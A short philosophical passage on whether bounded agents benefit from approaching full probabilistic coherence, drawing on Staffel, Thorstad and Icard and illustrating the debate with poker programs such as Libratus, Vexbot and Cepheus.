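In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel defends full coherence as an ideal that agents can approach by degrees. She argues that an agent that cannot reach it can still benefit from getting closer, because its beliefs can become more accurate and its guaranteed losses to a clever bookmaker can shrink.

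David Thorstad argues in *The Accuracy-Coherence Tradeoff in Cognition* that becoming more coherent is not always worth the effort. An agent with several specialised methods may judge more accurately than one with a single method, even if the specialised methods sometimes contradict each other. Libratus seems to fit this description, because its precomputed strategy and the solutions it computed during play could give different values for the same hand. Making them agree everywhere would have taken computing time that it could have used to play better.

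In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), Thomas Icard considers agents whose computation uses up resources and looks for conditions under which approximately Bayesian behaviour is the best they can do. Whether a bounded agent should be roughly Bayesian then depends on the task and on how much its computation uses up.

Poker supports both Staffel and Thorstad, in different cases. Vexbot lost chips because its incoherent model of its opponents made it fold too often. Tracking a range by Bayes' rule takes so little computation in heads-up play that a program has little reason to use another method. The bookmaker's guaranteed profit is closely analogous to exploitability, since both measure what the most skilful adversary could take, but Hyperborean 2009 lost little to Cepheus because Cepheus was not playing to exploit its weaknesses.
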